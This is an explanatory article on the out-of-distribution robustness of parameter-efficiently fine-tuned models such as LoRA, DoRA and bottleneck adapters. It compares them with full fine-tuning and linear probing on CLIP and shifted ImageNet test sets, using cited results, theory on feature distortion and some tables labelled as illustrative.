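# Robustness of parameter-efficient fine-tuned models under domain shift and out-of-distribution inputs

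## What are parameter-efficient fine-tuning and out-of-distribution robustness?

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) is a family of methods for adapting a large pre-trained neural network to a new task by training a small set of added or selected parameters and leaving the rest of the network frozen. Out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness is a model's ability to keep working when its inputs come from a different source than its training data. Fine-tuned models need this robustness because most are adapted on narrow data. For example, a firm may train a general model on a few thousand of its own documents or photographs and eventually use it on other kinds. It is reasonable to hope that PEFT helps, since a network whose weights have mostly stayed the same should keep most of its original abilities. Testing this requires choosing measures and baselines carefully.

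### Training all of a model, or a little of it

In pre-training, a developer trains a network on a large, general collection of data, such as web text or captioned images, to give it broad abilities that aren't specialized for any one task. Full fine-tuning then continues training every weight on data for a particular task. This produces another complete copy of the model for each task, so supporting many tasks takes a lot of storage. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) calculated the storage needed for GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Each fully fine-tuned copy takes 350 GB, so a hundred take about 35 TB. With their parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) method, each adaptation took 35 MB, and a hundred adaptations plus the one shared model took about 354 GB.

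At the other extreme, linear probing freezes the rest of the network and trains only the final classifier, the matrix that turns the network's last internal representation into scores for the labels. This takes very little compute, but if the frozen representation lacks information that the task needs, the classifier cannot recover it.

PEFT falls between linear probing and full fine-tuning in the resources it needs, but not always in accuracy. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, compared the three approaches on 19 image classification tasks with only 1,000 training images each. Linear probing scored 61.9% overall, full fine-tuning 70.0%, and LoRA, the PEFT method described next, 76.5%. On one task, which used small everyday photographs in 100 classes, full fine-tuning scored only 62.4%, compared with 78.1%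 for linear probing, presumably because it overfitted. PEFT can therefore be worth choosing for accuracy as well as for saving storage, at least when training data are scarce.

### The main PEFT methods

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is probably the best known. A Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models and many image models, is a stack of layers, and each layer holds several large weight matrices. Take one of these, W₀, with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes it and learns a correction:

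W = W₀ + BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or k. BA has the same dimensions as W₀, but it can change the output in at most r independent directions. Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero, so that training begins exactly at the pre-trained model. They also multiply the correction by α/r, where α is a constant, which reduces the need to retune the training settings when the rank changes. The correction to one weight matrix is called an adapter block, and a Transformer layer can have several. Hu and colleagues add adapter blocks only to the matrices of the attention mechanism, the part of a layer that lets each position in the input use information from the others.

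A 768 by 768 matrix, a common size in smaller Transformers, has 589,824 weights. At rank 8, B and A have 6,144 entries each, so LoRA trains 12,288 numbers, about 2% of the original count. The number trained grows in proportion to the rank. Training fewer numbers does not limit how large they can become, so a small adapter can still change a model's behaviour a great deal.

After training, one can add BA to W₀, and the merged model runs as fast as the original. Subtracting BA recovers W₀ exactly, and one can also add only a fraction of BA. Full fine-tuning allows the same if someone has kept the old weights, which LoRA does by design.

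DoRA (weight-decomposed low-rank adaptation) came out of a comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DoRA*, treated each column of a weight matrix as an arrow with a length and a direction, and tracked how far training altered each. Under LoRA the two changes rose together. Under full fine-tuning they tended to trade off, so that a matrix with a large change in direction had a small change in length, or the reverse. DoRA gives the lengths their own trained parameters and leaves the directions to LoRA:

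W = m · (W₀ + BA) / ‖W₀ + BA‖

The division brings every column to length one, and m, a list of trained lengths, starts at the column lengths of W₀. DoRA adds few trainable parameters to LoRA. In *CrossVLA* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, LoRA at rank 32 trained 33.55 million parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model, and DoRA trained 34.08 million. Peak memory use during evaluation rose from 17.93 GB with LoRA to 26.17 GB with DoRA, because that implementation rebuilt the full adjusted matrices at every pass. Liu and colleagues point out that DoRA can be merged into the weights before use, as LoRA can.

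Bottleneck adapters are an older method. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) inserted two small modules into each Transformer layer. Each module reduces a vector of d numbers to m numbers, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to d numbers and adds it to the original vector. It has 2md + d + m parameters, or 99,136 for d = 768 and m = 64. Its weights start near zero, so at first it passes its input through almost unchanged. On GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks, the method scored 80.0 against 80.4 for full fine-tuning while training 3.6% as many parameters per task. Because of the nonlinear function, the module cannot be merged into the neighbouring weights, so it adds delay. Hu and colleagues measured 20% to 30% more delay on single short inputs with a mid-sized GPT-2.

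Houlsby and colleagues called these modules "adapters". *Adapters* (2023), which presents a software library for PEFT methods, uses the term for the whole family. The wider usage is more convenient here, so "adapter" means any trained add-on that a PEFT method produces, and "bottleneck adapter" means the 2019 design.

Prompt tuning and prefix tuning leave the model's weights unchanged and train extra vectors that the model processes along with the input. A language model normally turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector before processing it. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) put a few extra vectors, which correspond to no real word, in front of the input and trained only those. For a model of 11 billion parameters, a prompt of five vectors has 20,480 parameters. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) placed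 trained vectors at every layer as well as at the input. These vectors can influence the model's processing at more points, and they amount to about 0.1% of the model's parameters. Both teams claimed an advantage over full fine-tuning on unfamiliar domains or topics, so the hope that PEFT is more robust dates from the early work on these methods.

Bias-only tuning adapts a model without adding parameters to its existing layers. A network layer usually multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then adds a list of constants, called biases. *BitFit* (2021) proposes training only the biases and the final classifier. In the base version of BERT, a widely used text model, the biases make up 0.09% of the parameters.

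Parameter-efficient methods can reach similar accuracy while making different predictions. Mai and colleagues carefully tuned 14 of them, and most scored within a few points of one another. Yet most methods disagreed on about 20% of individual predictions in two of the image tasks, and on about 35% in a third. A result about LoRA is therefore weak evidence about prompt tuning, and a paper with "PEFT" in its title often covers only one or two methods.

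### Three things that go by the name of robustness

Papers on fine-tuning use "robustness" for at least three abilities, and a model can have one while lacking another.

Robustness most often means accuracy under domain shift, where the inputs change but the task and labels stay the same. For example, a classifier fine-tuned on photographs should still label a pencil drawing of a violin as "violin". In *Fine Tuning without Catastrophic Forgetting via Selective Low Rank Adaptation*, Akbarian Bafghi, Bagwell and colleagues (2025) formally describe this shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while the relation between an input and its label, P(Y|X), stays the same. In a similar test on text, Li and Liang trained models to describe data tables from nine subject categories, including monuments, and tested them on five categories that were absent from the training data.

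Some shifts occur naturally, as when someone photographs the same objects in another country or at another time of day. Others are synthetic, as when a researcher adds noise or blur, or alters an image to fool the model. Robustness to one kind poorly predicts robustness to the other. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) studied only natural shifts in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, partly because several remedies that work on synthetic shifts had failed to carry over to natural ones.

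Robustness can also mean retention, the survival of the model's ability on other tasks. Here the labels change too, or the whole task does. For example, a trainer might adapt a general image-and-text model to name objects in photographs, then test whether it can still match pictures with captions. Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, made their model more accurate both on ImageNet and on shifted versions of it, but reduced its performance at matching images with captions by 28%. Whether such a model appears more robust than the original or damaged therefore depends on which tests are reported.

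The remaining sense of robustness is the ability to recognise unfamiliar inputs. For example, a model that sorts photographs into breeds of dog and cat might receive an X-ray of a hand. No label is right, so accuracy can't be measured, and the desired output is low confidence or a signal that the input does not belong. Calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right, is related but measured separately.

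### CLIP and the shifted versions of ImageNet

Much of the evidence from images concerns CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Its image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into a vector. Training pulls the vectors of an image and its own caption together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. The trained model can classify images zero-shot, meaning without training on examples of the task. Each class name is written as a short caption, and the model picks the class whose caption vector is closest to the image's vector. This is useful for studying fine-tuning because researchers can score the original model on the same test as its fine-tuned versions.

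The experiment of Mai and colleagues is typical. They took the text encoder's vectors for the class names as the starting values of a classifier, discarded the text encoder, and trained the classifier together with an adapter in the image encoder. The training data were 100 photographs for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Accuracy on ImageNet's own test images is then the in-distribution (ID) accuracy. For OOD accuracy, researchers usually draw on five other collections:

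- ImageNet-V2 is a fresh set of photographs, gathered by following the original procedure as closely as possible.
- ImageNet-R has renditions, such as paintings and cartoons, of 200 of the classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch has sketches of all 1,000 classes.
- ImageNet-A has natural photographs from 200 classes that an older network, a ResNet-50, got wrong.
- ObjectNet has household objects in unusual positions and settings, seen from unusual angles. Only the classes that it shares with ImageNet count.

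These datasets test quite different kinds of shift. ImageNet-V2 looks almost the same as ImageNet to a person, while ImageNet-A is hard because its images were chosen because one particular network misclassified them. Mai and colleagues report an average over the first four datasets, as is common. Such an average can hide that a method does well on drawings but badly on hard photographs.

### Effective robustness

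Raw OOD accuracy has a drawback as a measure. Models that do better on ImageNet generally do better on its shifted versions as well, so a higher OOD score may show only that the model is better all round. Effective robustness corrects for this. One takes a large set of reference models, plots the OOD accuracy of each against its ID accuracy, and fits a trend. In the notation of Andreassen and colleagues, the effective robustness of a model f is

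ρ(f) = acc_out(f) − β(acc_in(f))

where acc_out is the model's OOD accuracy, acc_in its ID accuracy, and β the OOD accuracy that the trend predicts from a given ID accuracy. The points fall closest to a straight line after one converts each accuracy a to its logit, log(a / (1 − a)), which is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. One fits the line on that scale and converts the prediction back.

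An example with invented numbers, for illustration only, shows how it works. Suppose the trend is that the odds of a right answer halve between the ID test and the OOD test. A model with 80% ID accuracy has odds of 4 to 1. The trend predicts odds of 2 to 1 on the OOD test, which is 66.7%. If the model in fact scores 71%, its effective robustness is 4.3 points. Here is that model next to two others:

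| Model (illustrative) | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy predicted by the trend | Actual OOD accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched pre-trained model | 60% | 42.9% | 58% | +15.1 |
| After full fine-tuning | 80% | 66.7% | 67% | +0.3 |
| After PEFT | 80% | 66.7% | 71% | +4.3 |

The untouched model has by far the highest effective robustness and the lowest OOD accuracy. Both fine-tuned models gained accuracy on the shifted test but lost effective robustness, because their OOD accuracy rose less than their ID gains predicted. Andreassen and colleagues saw the same pattern in real training runs, where effective robustness gradually disappeared while accuracy on both tests was still rising. Raw accuracy is the better measure for someone who only wants the most correct answers on shifted inputs, while effective robustness is the better guide to whether a model has some quality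 that ordinary improvement on the training task would not bring.

That quality is rare. Andreassen and colleagues report that only a handful of the 204 ImageNet models in an earlier survey had any of it. Their most notable example is zero-shot CLIP. But CLIP with a linear probe has none on ImageNet-V2, even though linear probing leaves the encoder unchanged. This suggests that freezing weights does not guarantee robustness.

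### Two yardsticks

Whether PEFT keeps robustness depends on which model the adapted model is compared with. Comparing it with the untouched pre-trained model shows how much robustness is lost by adapting at all. Comparing it with a fully fine-tuned model shows which method is better for someone who has to adapt the model anyway. In the illustrative table, effective robustness is higher after PEFT than after full fine-tuning but much lower than in the untouched model, so the answer is no by the first comparison and yes by the second.

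Published claims often rest on only one of the comparisons. Mai and colleagues found that CLIP averaged 55.9% on their four shifted test sets after fine-tuning with LoRA, against 42.5% after full fine-tuning. Despite this 13-point lead, the LoRA model could still score lower than CLIP did before fine-tuning.

Full fine-tuning is also an inconsistent baseline, because there are many ways to do it. Mai and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on 100 images per class. Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues used FLYP, a method that imitates CLIP's original image-and-caption training, and their fully fine-tuned model did better on shifted images than CLIP without fine-tuning. The same adapter might look impressive compared with the first kind of full fine-tuning but ordinary compared with the second.

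For some models, performance before fine-tuning is hard to use as a baseline. DINO, an image model trained without labels or captions, has no classifier or text encoder, so it cannot name what is in an image before fine-tuning. Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues instead tested its internal representation. They assigned each ImageNet picture a label from the 20 labelled pictures that the network represented most similarly, and compared the accuracy of these labels before and after fine-tuning. This measures how well the model retains the structure of the old data, but it does not give the original model's score on the new task.

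## Why does training on a narrow domain cost robustness?

The best-known explanation comes from work on full fine-tuning. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared full fine-tuning with linear probing on ten shifted test sets, using CLIP and several other pre-trained image networks. The averages were:

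| Method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning scored about 2 points higher than linear probing on in-distribution data but about 7 points lower on shifted data. This seems odd at first, since full fine-tuning can produce every model that linear probing can, and many more.

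The gap between linear probing and full fine-tuning depended on how much the test data differed from the training data. On the renditions in ImageNet-R, linear probing scored 70.6% and full fine-tuning 52.4%. On ImageNet-V2, which is much closer to the training data, full fine-tuning scored 71.5% and linear probing 69.7%. Full fine-tuning also did better on CIFAR-10.1, a close copy of a test set of small photographs, scoring 92.3% to linear probing's 82.7%.

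### Feature distortion in a two-layer linear model

Kumar and colleagues explain the result with a model that is simple enough to analyse exactly. For an input x, a list of d numbers, the prediction is

ŷ = vᵀFx

F is a matrix with k rows and d columns that turns the input into k features. The classifier v is a list of k weights, one for each feature. Training minimises the squared error. The argument assumes that:

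- The true answer has the same form, y = v\*ᵀF\*x, for familiar and shifted inputs alike, so one set of features suits both.
- The pre-trained features F₀ are good, meaning that they differ from F\* by at most a small ε once one allows for a rotation.
- The training inputs cover only some of the d directions, while the shifted inputs also contain others.
- The classifier starts at random values or at zero, as is usual for a new task, and so is far from v\*.

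For one training example, the gradient of the error with respect to F is

2(ŷ − y) · v · xᵀ

The bracket is the model's error, which is large at first because the classifier is wrong. A random classifier therefore causes large changes in features that were already good. A classifier that starts at zero causes no change on the first step, but the features begin to change once the classifier is no longer zero. Because of the factor xᵀ, each update changes F only along the training input. If a direction u is orthogonal to every training input, then xᵀu = 0 and the features Fu stay exactly as they were after pre-training.

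The classifier changes at the same time and ends up fitting the altered features. It then no longer fits the features in the other directions, which have not changed. Kumar and colleagues call the uneven change in the features "feature distortion".

As an invented example, suppose each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the true output is y = 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂. Pre-training has learned one feature, F = (0.8, 0.6), which is exactly right, so the correct classifier is v = 1. In every training example, x₂ happens to be zero. Linear probing keeps F fixed, fits 0.8v = 0.8 and gets v = 1, which is correct for all inputs. Full fine-tuning from v = 0 raises both v and the first entry of F. With very small steps, it stops at about v = 0.736 and F = (1.087, 0.6). The training error is zero because the product for x₁ is 0.8, but the model now multiplies x₂ by 0.736 × 0.6 = 0.442 instead of 0.6. This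 mistake doesn't affect the training error because x₂ is always zero in the training data.

The general theorem gives a minimum for the OOD error that holds at every moment of training:

√L_ood ≥ √σ_min · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ]

L_ood is the mean squared error on shifted inputs, and σ_min measures how much those inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. θ is the largest angle between the directions the features use and the directions missing from the training data. The true coefficients are w\* = F\*ᵀv\*. The remaining term, φ² = |(v₀ᵀv\*)² − (v\*ᵀv\*)²|, measures how badly the starting classifier v₀ fits. In the example, if the shifted inputs vary by one unit in each direction, the formula gives a minimum error of 0.15, and the actual error is 0.158.

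If the classifier starts out correct, φ is zero and the inequality no longer guarantees any damage. The guarantee also disappears if the pre-trained features are poor, because a large ε makes the right-hand side negative.

### How well the account fits real networks

The bound applies throughout training, so stopping early should not be enough to make full fine-tuning robust. Kumar and colleagues tested this by choosing the stopping point and learning rate that gave the best OOD accuracy, which a practitioner could not normally do. Full fine-tuning's OOD accuracy rose to 61.3%, still below linear probing's 67.1%.

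Their direct measurement of the features supports the account less well. They fine-tuned a network on 17 kinds of animal and tested it on subtypes missing from the training data, such as brown bears after training on black bears. Features for familiar images moved by an average distance of 0.0188, and features for the unfamiliar subtypes moved by 0.0167. The unfamiliar features moved less, as predicted, but still almost nine-tenths as far. So features stay fixed in untrained directions in the linear model, but in real networks they at most tend to move less. *FACT* (2026), on choosing which examples to use for fine-tuning, still repeats the argument and acknowledges that it is a simplification.

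Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended the account to Transformers. They approximated one pass of training by assuming that the network responds to small weight changes in a straight line. The change in the features of any input x is then

η · Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) · Vᵀδᵢ

Here η is the learning rate, V is the starting classifier, and δᵢ is the gap between the correct label of training example i and the model's predicted probabilities. K(x, xᵢ) measures how strongly a weight change prompted by xᵢ affects the features of x. In the linear model, K is zero for orthogonal inputs, which reproduces the result of Kumar and colleagues. In a Transformer, it generally isn't zero, so we should expect the features of OOD inputs to change somewhat too.

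### Training the classifier first

The theory suggests a remedy that takes little extra compute, which is to train the classifier alone until it fits the pre-trained features, then train the whole model. Practitioners had already used this two-step method, but not to improve robustness. It gave the best averages in the table above, and it moved the features of the animal images only about a twentieth as far as ordinary full fine-tuning did. Kumar and colleagues prove that it removes the OOD error in the linear model if the pre-trained features are perfect. They acknowledge that this result is modest, because linear probing alone would be enough in that case. They also mention weight interpolation, which averages the original and fine-tuned weights, as a promising alternative.

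Tomihari and Sato argue that the recipe works partly because the classifier fits well and partly because its weights are large. On RTE, a dataset where the model decides whether one text follows from another, linear probing raised the size of the classifier's weights from 0.78 to 31. With larger weights, a small change in the features changes the output a lot, so training moves the features less. When they scaled the weights up artificially, feature movement shrank almost steadily.

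A randomly initialized classifier can't be the whole cause of the loss, though. When Mai and colleagues compared PEFT methods, they initialized the classifier with CLIP's caption vectors, and full fine-tuning still did far worse than LoRA on shifted images.

Recent theory also casts doubt on linear probing before full fine-tuning as a remedy. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied a small nonlinear network that already has all but one of the features it needs (20 of 21 in their experiment). Linear probing can use only the old features, so it gives them weights that partly make up for the missing one. When full training begins and the network learns the new feature, those weights have to change again, and the old features change with them. Linear probing therefore only delayed the distortion, which ended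 up about as large as under ordinary full fine-tuning. Giving the inner layer a much lower learning rate than the classifier almost prevented the distortion but required more training.

This result comes from artificial data, and Boursier and Flammarion did not test shifted inputs. Kumar and colleagues had found that classifier-first training did better on their animal images than a higher learning rate for the classifier. It isn't clear which remedy is best for a large network, but there is now good reason to doubt that classifier-first training protects features through a long training run.

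### Are the features really worse?

Fine-tuning can change a model's features without making them worse. Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, fine-tuned image classifiers on about half of the classes in a dataset and then tested them on all of them. In one case, accuracy on the absent classes fell from about 23% to 3%. But when they discarded the classifier and assigned each image to the class with the nearest average features, accuracy on the absent classes was higher than before fine-tuning. The features had improved, but the classifier's scores had become biased towards the classes used for fine-tuning. Adding a single constant to the scores of the absent classes recovered much of the lost accuracy.

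This experiment concerns missing classes, whereas Kumar and colleagues studied changed inputs, so the findings don't conflict. In both, a mismatch between classifier and features causes errors, and a better classifier could remove some of them. But improving the classifier isn't always enough. Boursier and Flammarion refitted the output weights before measuring distortion and still found damage, so in their setting the features had deteriorated.

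How much fine-tuning changes the features may also depend on how the network's weights were set before pre-training. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analysed a simplified linear network and found that smaller starting weights in the earlier layers let fine-tuning both reuse old features and refine them. This improved accuracy on new tasks that needed a subset of the old features. They did not study shifted inputs, but their result suggests that not every change in the features is harmful.

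### How effective robustness falls while accuracy rises

Andreassen and colleagues found that effective robustness rose at first during fine-tuning, peaked in the middle, and then declined while accuracy was still rising. Networks trained from scratch had no significant effective robustness at any point.

Suppose again that the odds of a right answer halve between the ID test and the OOD test for a typical model. A fine-tuning run might then look like this:

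| Point in training (illustrative) | ID accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | Actual OOD accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 33.3% | 36% | +2.7 |
| Middle | 70% | 53.8% | 60% | +6.2 |
| Late | 80% | 66.7% | 70% | +3.3 |
| End | 90% | 81.8% | 82% | +0.2 |

From the middle to the end of training, ID accuracy rises 20 points, from 70% to 90%, while OOD accuracy rises 22 points. A typical model with the same ID improvement would gain 28 points in OOD accuracy, so effective robustness falls.

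Fine-tuning also makes the model's individual answers more like those of other models. Andreassen and colleagues collected the ImageNet images that every one of their reference models got wrong. At its peak of effective robustness, their best model labelled 10% of these images correctly. By the end of training, its pattern of agreement with other models had become similar to the pattern among those models. They suspect that pre-training on large and varied data had made different images hard for this model than for the others, and fine-tuning on ImageNet seems to have removed that difference.

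Distortion cannot fully explain this decline, because Andreassen and colleagues report that the model lost effective robustness in much the same way when they trained only the last layer and left the features frozen. The two teams relied on different shifts, which may explain why linear probing had good OOD results in the other team's work. Most of Andreassen and colleagues' experiments used ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.1, the two close copies on which linear probing had trailed full fine-tuning. In their runs, effective robustness vanished on ImageNet-V2, but some survived on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, so preserved features may matter more when the images look very different.

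Preventing a model from forgetting its old task does not necessarily make it more robust on the new one. A small network pre-trained on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39% accuracy on ImageNet while learning to classify CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs that CIFAR-10.1 imitates. Mixing ImageNet images into the training data kept ImageNet accuracy at 63%, but effective robustness was no higher than without them.

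### The hypothesis that PEFT protects robustness

If changes to the pre-trained features cause much of the loss, PEFT should preserve more robustness than full fine-tuning, because frozen weights should keep those features largely intact. Kumar and colleagues offered their theory as a reason why earlier papers had found that lightweight methods do better under shift. But their theorems compare full fine-tuning with linear probing, which leaves the features unchanged. An adapter inside the network does change them, even though the original weights stay frozen, so the hypothesis needs three further assumptions.

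One reason LoRA can distort features less than full fine-tuning is that the adapter's effect is small. Tomihari and Sato show that in a linear model, over one pass of training, LoRA changes the features in nearly the same pattern as full fine-tuning, multiplied by σ²r, where r is the rank and σ² is the variance of the random starting values in LoRA's matrix A. When this factor is small, the features move little, but a higher learning rate or longer training can make up the difference. In their RTE experiment, LoRA moved the features by an average distance of 10.6, and training the classifier first cut this to 4.6. LoRA therefore also causes some distortion that a better starting classifier can prevent.

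The hypothesis also assumes that the effect is confined to the new domain. LoRA's formula doesn't ensure this, because the correction BA applies to every input. If a direction u is absent from the training inputs to a linear layer, full fine-tuning leaves the layer's output W₀u unchanged, as argued above, but LoRA adds BAu. Training changes A only along the training inputs, but A starts with random values in all directions, so Au is generally not zero. Once B is no longer zero, the output for u changes too, and no training example has shaped that change to be useful.

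Finally, preserving pre-trained features helps little unless they suit the shifted data. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the animal experiment with a weaker pre-trained network, full fine-tuning beat linear probing on the shifted images by 71% to 66%. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) reports that in image Transformers, the final layers' features deteriorate more than the middle layers' when the new data differ from the pre-training data. More pre-training data does not guarantee robustness either. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found that the CLIP models with the largest pre-training sets lost the most robustness after fine-tuning on small datasets.

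## Do adapted image models stay accurate when the images change?

Some of the strongest evidence for PEFT on images comes from Mai and colleagues. Besides LoRA, whose score appeared earlier, they tested seven other PEFT methods on ImageNet and its shifted versions. They adapted the image encoder of a mid-sized CLIP (ViT-B/16, with about 86 million parameters), using 100 photographs per class. Every PEFT method beat full fine-tuning under shift by at least 12 points:

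| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Average on V2, R, Sketch and A | Lead over full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 75.0% | 42.5% | – |
| Bias-only tuning | 75.3% | 55.4% | 12.9 |
| LayerNorm tuning | 74.8% | 55.9% | 13.4 |
| Bottleneck adapter | 75.0% | 56.9% | 14.4 |
| AdaptFormer | 75.6% | 56.1% | 13.6 |
| RepAdapter | 76.5% | 56.2% | 13.7 |
| Convpass | 76.3% | 54.7% | 12.2 |
| LoRA | 76.6% | 55.9% | 13.4 |
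| FacT | 74.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 |

Five of these methods appear here for the first time. LayerNorm tuning trains only the constants that rescale and shift a layer's internal values. AdaptFormer, RepAdapter and Convpass are variants of the bottleneck adapter. AdaptFormer runs the module alongside part of the layer instead of after it, RepAdapter drops the nonlinear function so that the module can be merged into the weights, and Convpass adds a step that combines neighbouring patches of the image. FacT resembles LoRA, but it factorises the corrections to all the layers together, so the layers share parameters.

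The bottleneck adapter and full fine-tuning both scored 75.0% on ImageNet, so the adapter's 14.4-point lead in OOD accuracy doesn't come from better accuracy on ImageNet itself. Models with equal ID accuracy also have the same predicted OOD accuracy, so the two differ by the same 14.4 points in effective robustness, whichever trend line is used for the prediction.

The eight PEFT methods differ by only 2.2 points under shift, which is too little to choose between them, especially as Mai and colleagues give a single figure for each. The bottleneck adapter scored highest here but failed badly with a different pre-trained network. On DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, it identified pet breeds with 7.1% accuracy after training on 1,000 images, while LoRA reached 94.1%. Mai and colleagues suspect that a module placed in the main path of the network alters the features more than one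 placed alongside it.

They attribute PEFT's lead under shift to the small share of parameters it changes, which should leave CLIP's robust features mostly intact. The learning rate may also have contributed. They report a single small learning rate, 0.00003, for the robustness experiment, but they tuned the rate for each method in their main comparison of 19 tasks. Tomihari and Sato's analysis showed that LoRA usually moves the features less than full fine-tuning does at the same learning rate. Some of the gap could therefore reflect how far each model moved from CLIP, and full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate might have closed part of it.

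### How much of the lead depends on the baseline?

An experiment by Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues provides a check because it compared LoRA with a much stronger form of full fine-tuning, called FLYP ("finetune like you pretrain"). FLYP keeps both of CLIP's encoders, gives each training image a caption made from its class name, such as "a photo of a violin", and minimises the same loss as CLIP's pre-training. Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues used this loss for both full fine-tuning and LoRA. They trained on all of ImageNet, about 1.3 million photographs, whereas Mai and colleagues used 100,000.

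They report each test set separately, so one can calculate the average for the four sets in the table above:

| Training | Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average on V2, R, Sketch and A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 images per class, ordinary classifier | Full fine-tuning | 75.0% | 42.5% |
| 100 images per class, ordinary classifier | LoRA | 76.6% | 55.9% |
| None | Untouched CLIP | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| All of ImageNet, captions | Full fine-tuning (FLYP) | 82.5% | 60.6% |
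| All of ImageNet, captions | LoRA, rank 16 | 80.8% | 61.9% |

LoRA's lead under shift shrinks from 13.4 points to 1.3. DoRA at the same rank scored 61.6%, a lead of about one point. At the highest ranks, LoRA fell behind FLYP. So the PEFT advantage that Mai and colleagues measured comes partly from a weak baseline. Their own results support this, since full fine-tuning overtook PEFT on both ImageNet and the shifted sets once they blended the tuned weights with the original ones.

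It is harder to say why the second baseline is so much stronger, because the two experiments differ in several ways. FLYP used about 13 times as many images, a different loss and a learning rate a third as high, and it kept training the text encoder. The CLIP models may also have differed in size. None of the experiments described here varied these factors one at a time.

More data could plausibly explain part of the difference. Mai and colleagues also trained on three complete datasets of about 25,000 to 70,000 images. Full fine-tuning roughly matched PEFT on satellite photographs and computer-generated scenes, which look unlike the pre-training images, but PEFT stayed clearly ahead on CIFAR-100, a set of small everyday photographs. These are all ID results, as are those for the medical scans among their 19 small tasks. The test scans came from the same source as the training scans, so high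 PEFT accuracy on them is not evidence that the model will work on another hospital's scans.

The training recipe also seems to matter a lot. Kumar and colleagues' fully fine-tuned network came within 2 points of the FLYP model on ImageNet-V2 but was 19 points behind it on the paintings and cartoons of ImageNet-R.

Which estimate is more useful depends on a team's data and the method it would otherwise use. With only a hundred images per class and an ordinary classifier, PEFT looks like a large improvement. For a team that has plenty of labelled images and would use the caption-based method anyway, the expected gain in accuracy under shift is about one point, and full fine-tuning is 1.7 points better on ImageNet itself.

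Mai and colleagues' PEFT models look less robust when compared with CLIP before fine-tuning. If their CLIP's accuracy on shifted images started near the 59.5% in the second experiment, all eight PEFT methods lost roughly 3 to 5 points on those images while gaining accuracy on ImageNet. PEFT would then have prevented most, but not all, of the accuracy loss caused by full fine-tuning.

### Which shifted images account for the difference?

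In the FLYP experiment, both fine-tuned models scored higher than untouched CLIP on average, which suggests that fine-tuning made CLIP more accurate on shifted images. The separate scores that Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues report give a different impression:

| Test set | Untouched CLIP | Full fine-tuning (FLYP) | LoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs) | 61.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% |
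| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 77.7% | 71.3% | 74.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.3% | 49.4% | 49.5% |
| ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 50.0% | 48.3% | 51.5% |
| ObjectNet (unusual angles and settings) | 55.4% | 54.6% | 55.9% |
| Average of all five | 58.7% | 59.4% | 60.7% |
| Average without ImageNet-V2 | 57.9% | 55.9% | 57.9% |

The improvement in the average comes entirely from ImageNet-V2, the set that most resembles the training data. Across the other four sets, full fine-tuning lowered CLIP's average by about 2 points, while LoRA left it unchanged. Small gains on three of those sets offset LoRA's loss of about 3 points on renditions.

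This is still a good result for LoRA, because the model gained 12.5 points on ImageNet and, on average, lost no accuracy on images that looked very different. But that is a weaker claim than saying fine-tuning improved robustness. The result also fits the previous section, where full fine-tuning did well on close copies of the training data and badly on drawings. LoRA's lead over FLYP likewise comes mainly from ImageNet-R (3.4 points) and ImageNet-A (3.2 points), while LoRA is 1.4 points behind on ImageNet-V2. On this evidence, someone who expects only new photographs similar to the training images has little reason to choose LoRA for robustness.

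### Tasks other than ImageNet

PEFT had a much larger advantage in retaining what the model could already do. Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues tested the same ImageNet-trained models, without further training, on nine other image datasets, including aircraft, flowers and handwritten digits. Before fine-tuning, CLIP averaged 66.8% accuracy on these datasets. Full fine-tuning lowered the average to 52.8%, while LoRA at rank 16 lowered it to 64.2%. On flowers, accuracy fell from 71.0% to 39.1% with full fine-tuning, but only to 65.5% with LoRA.

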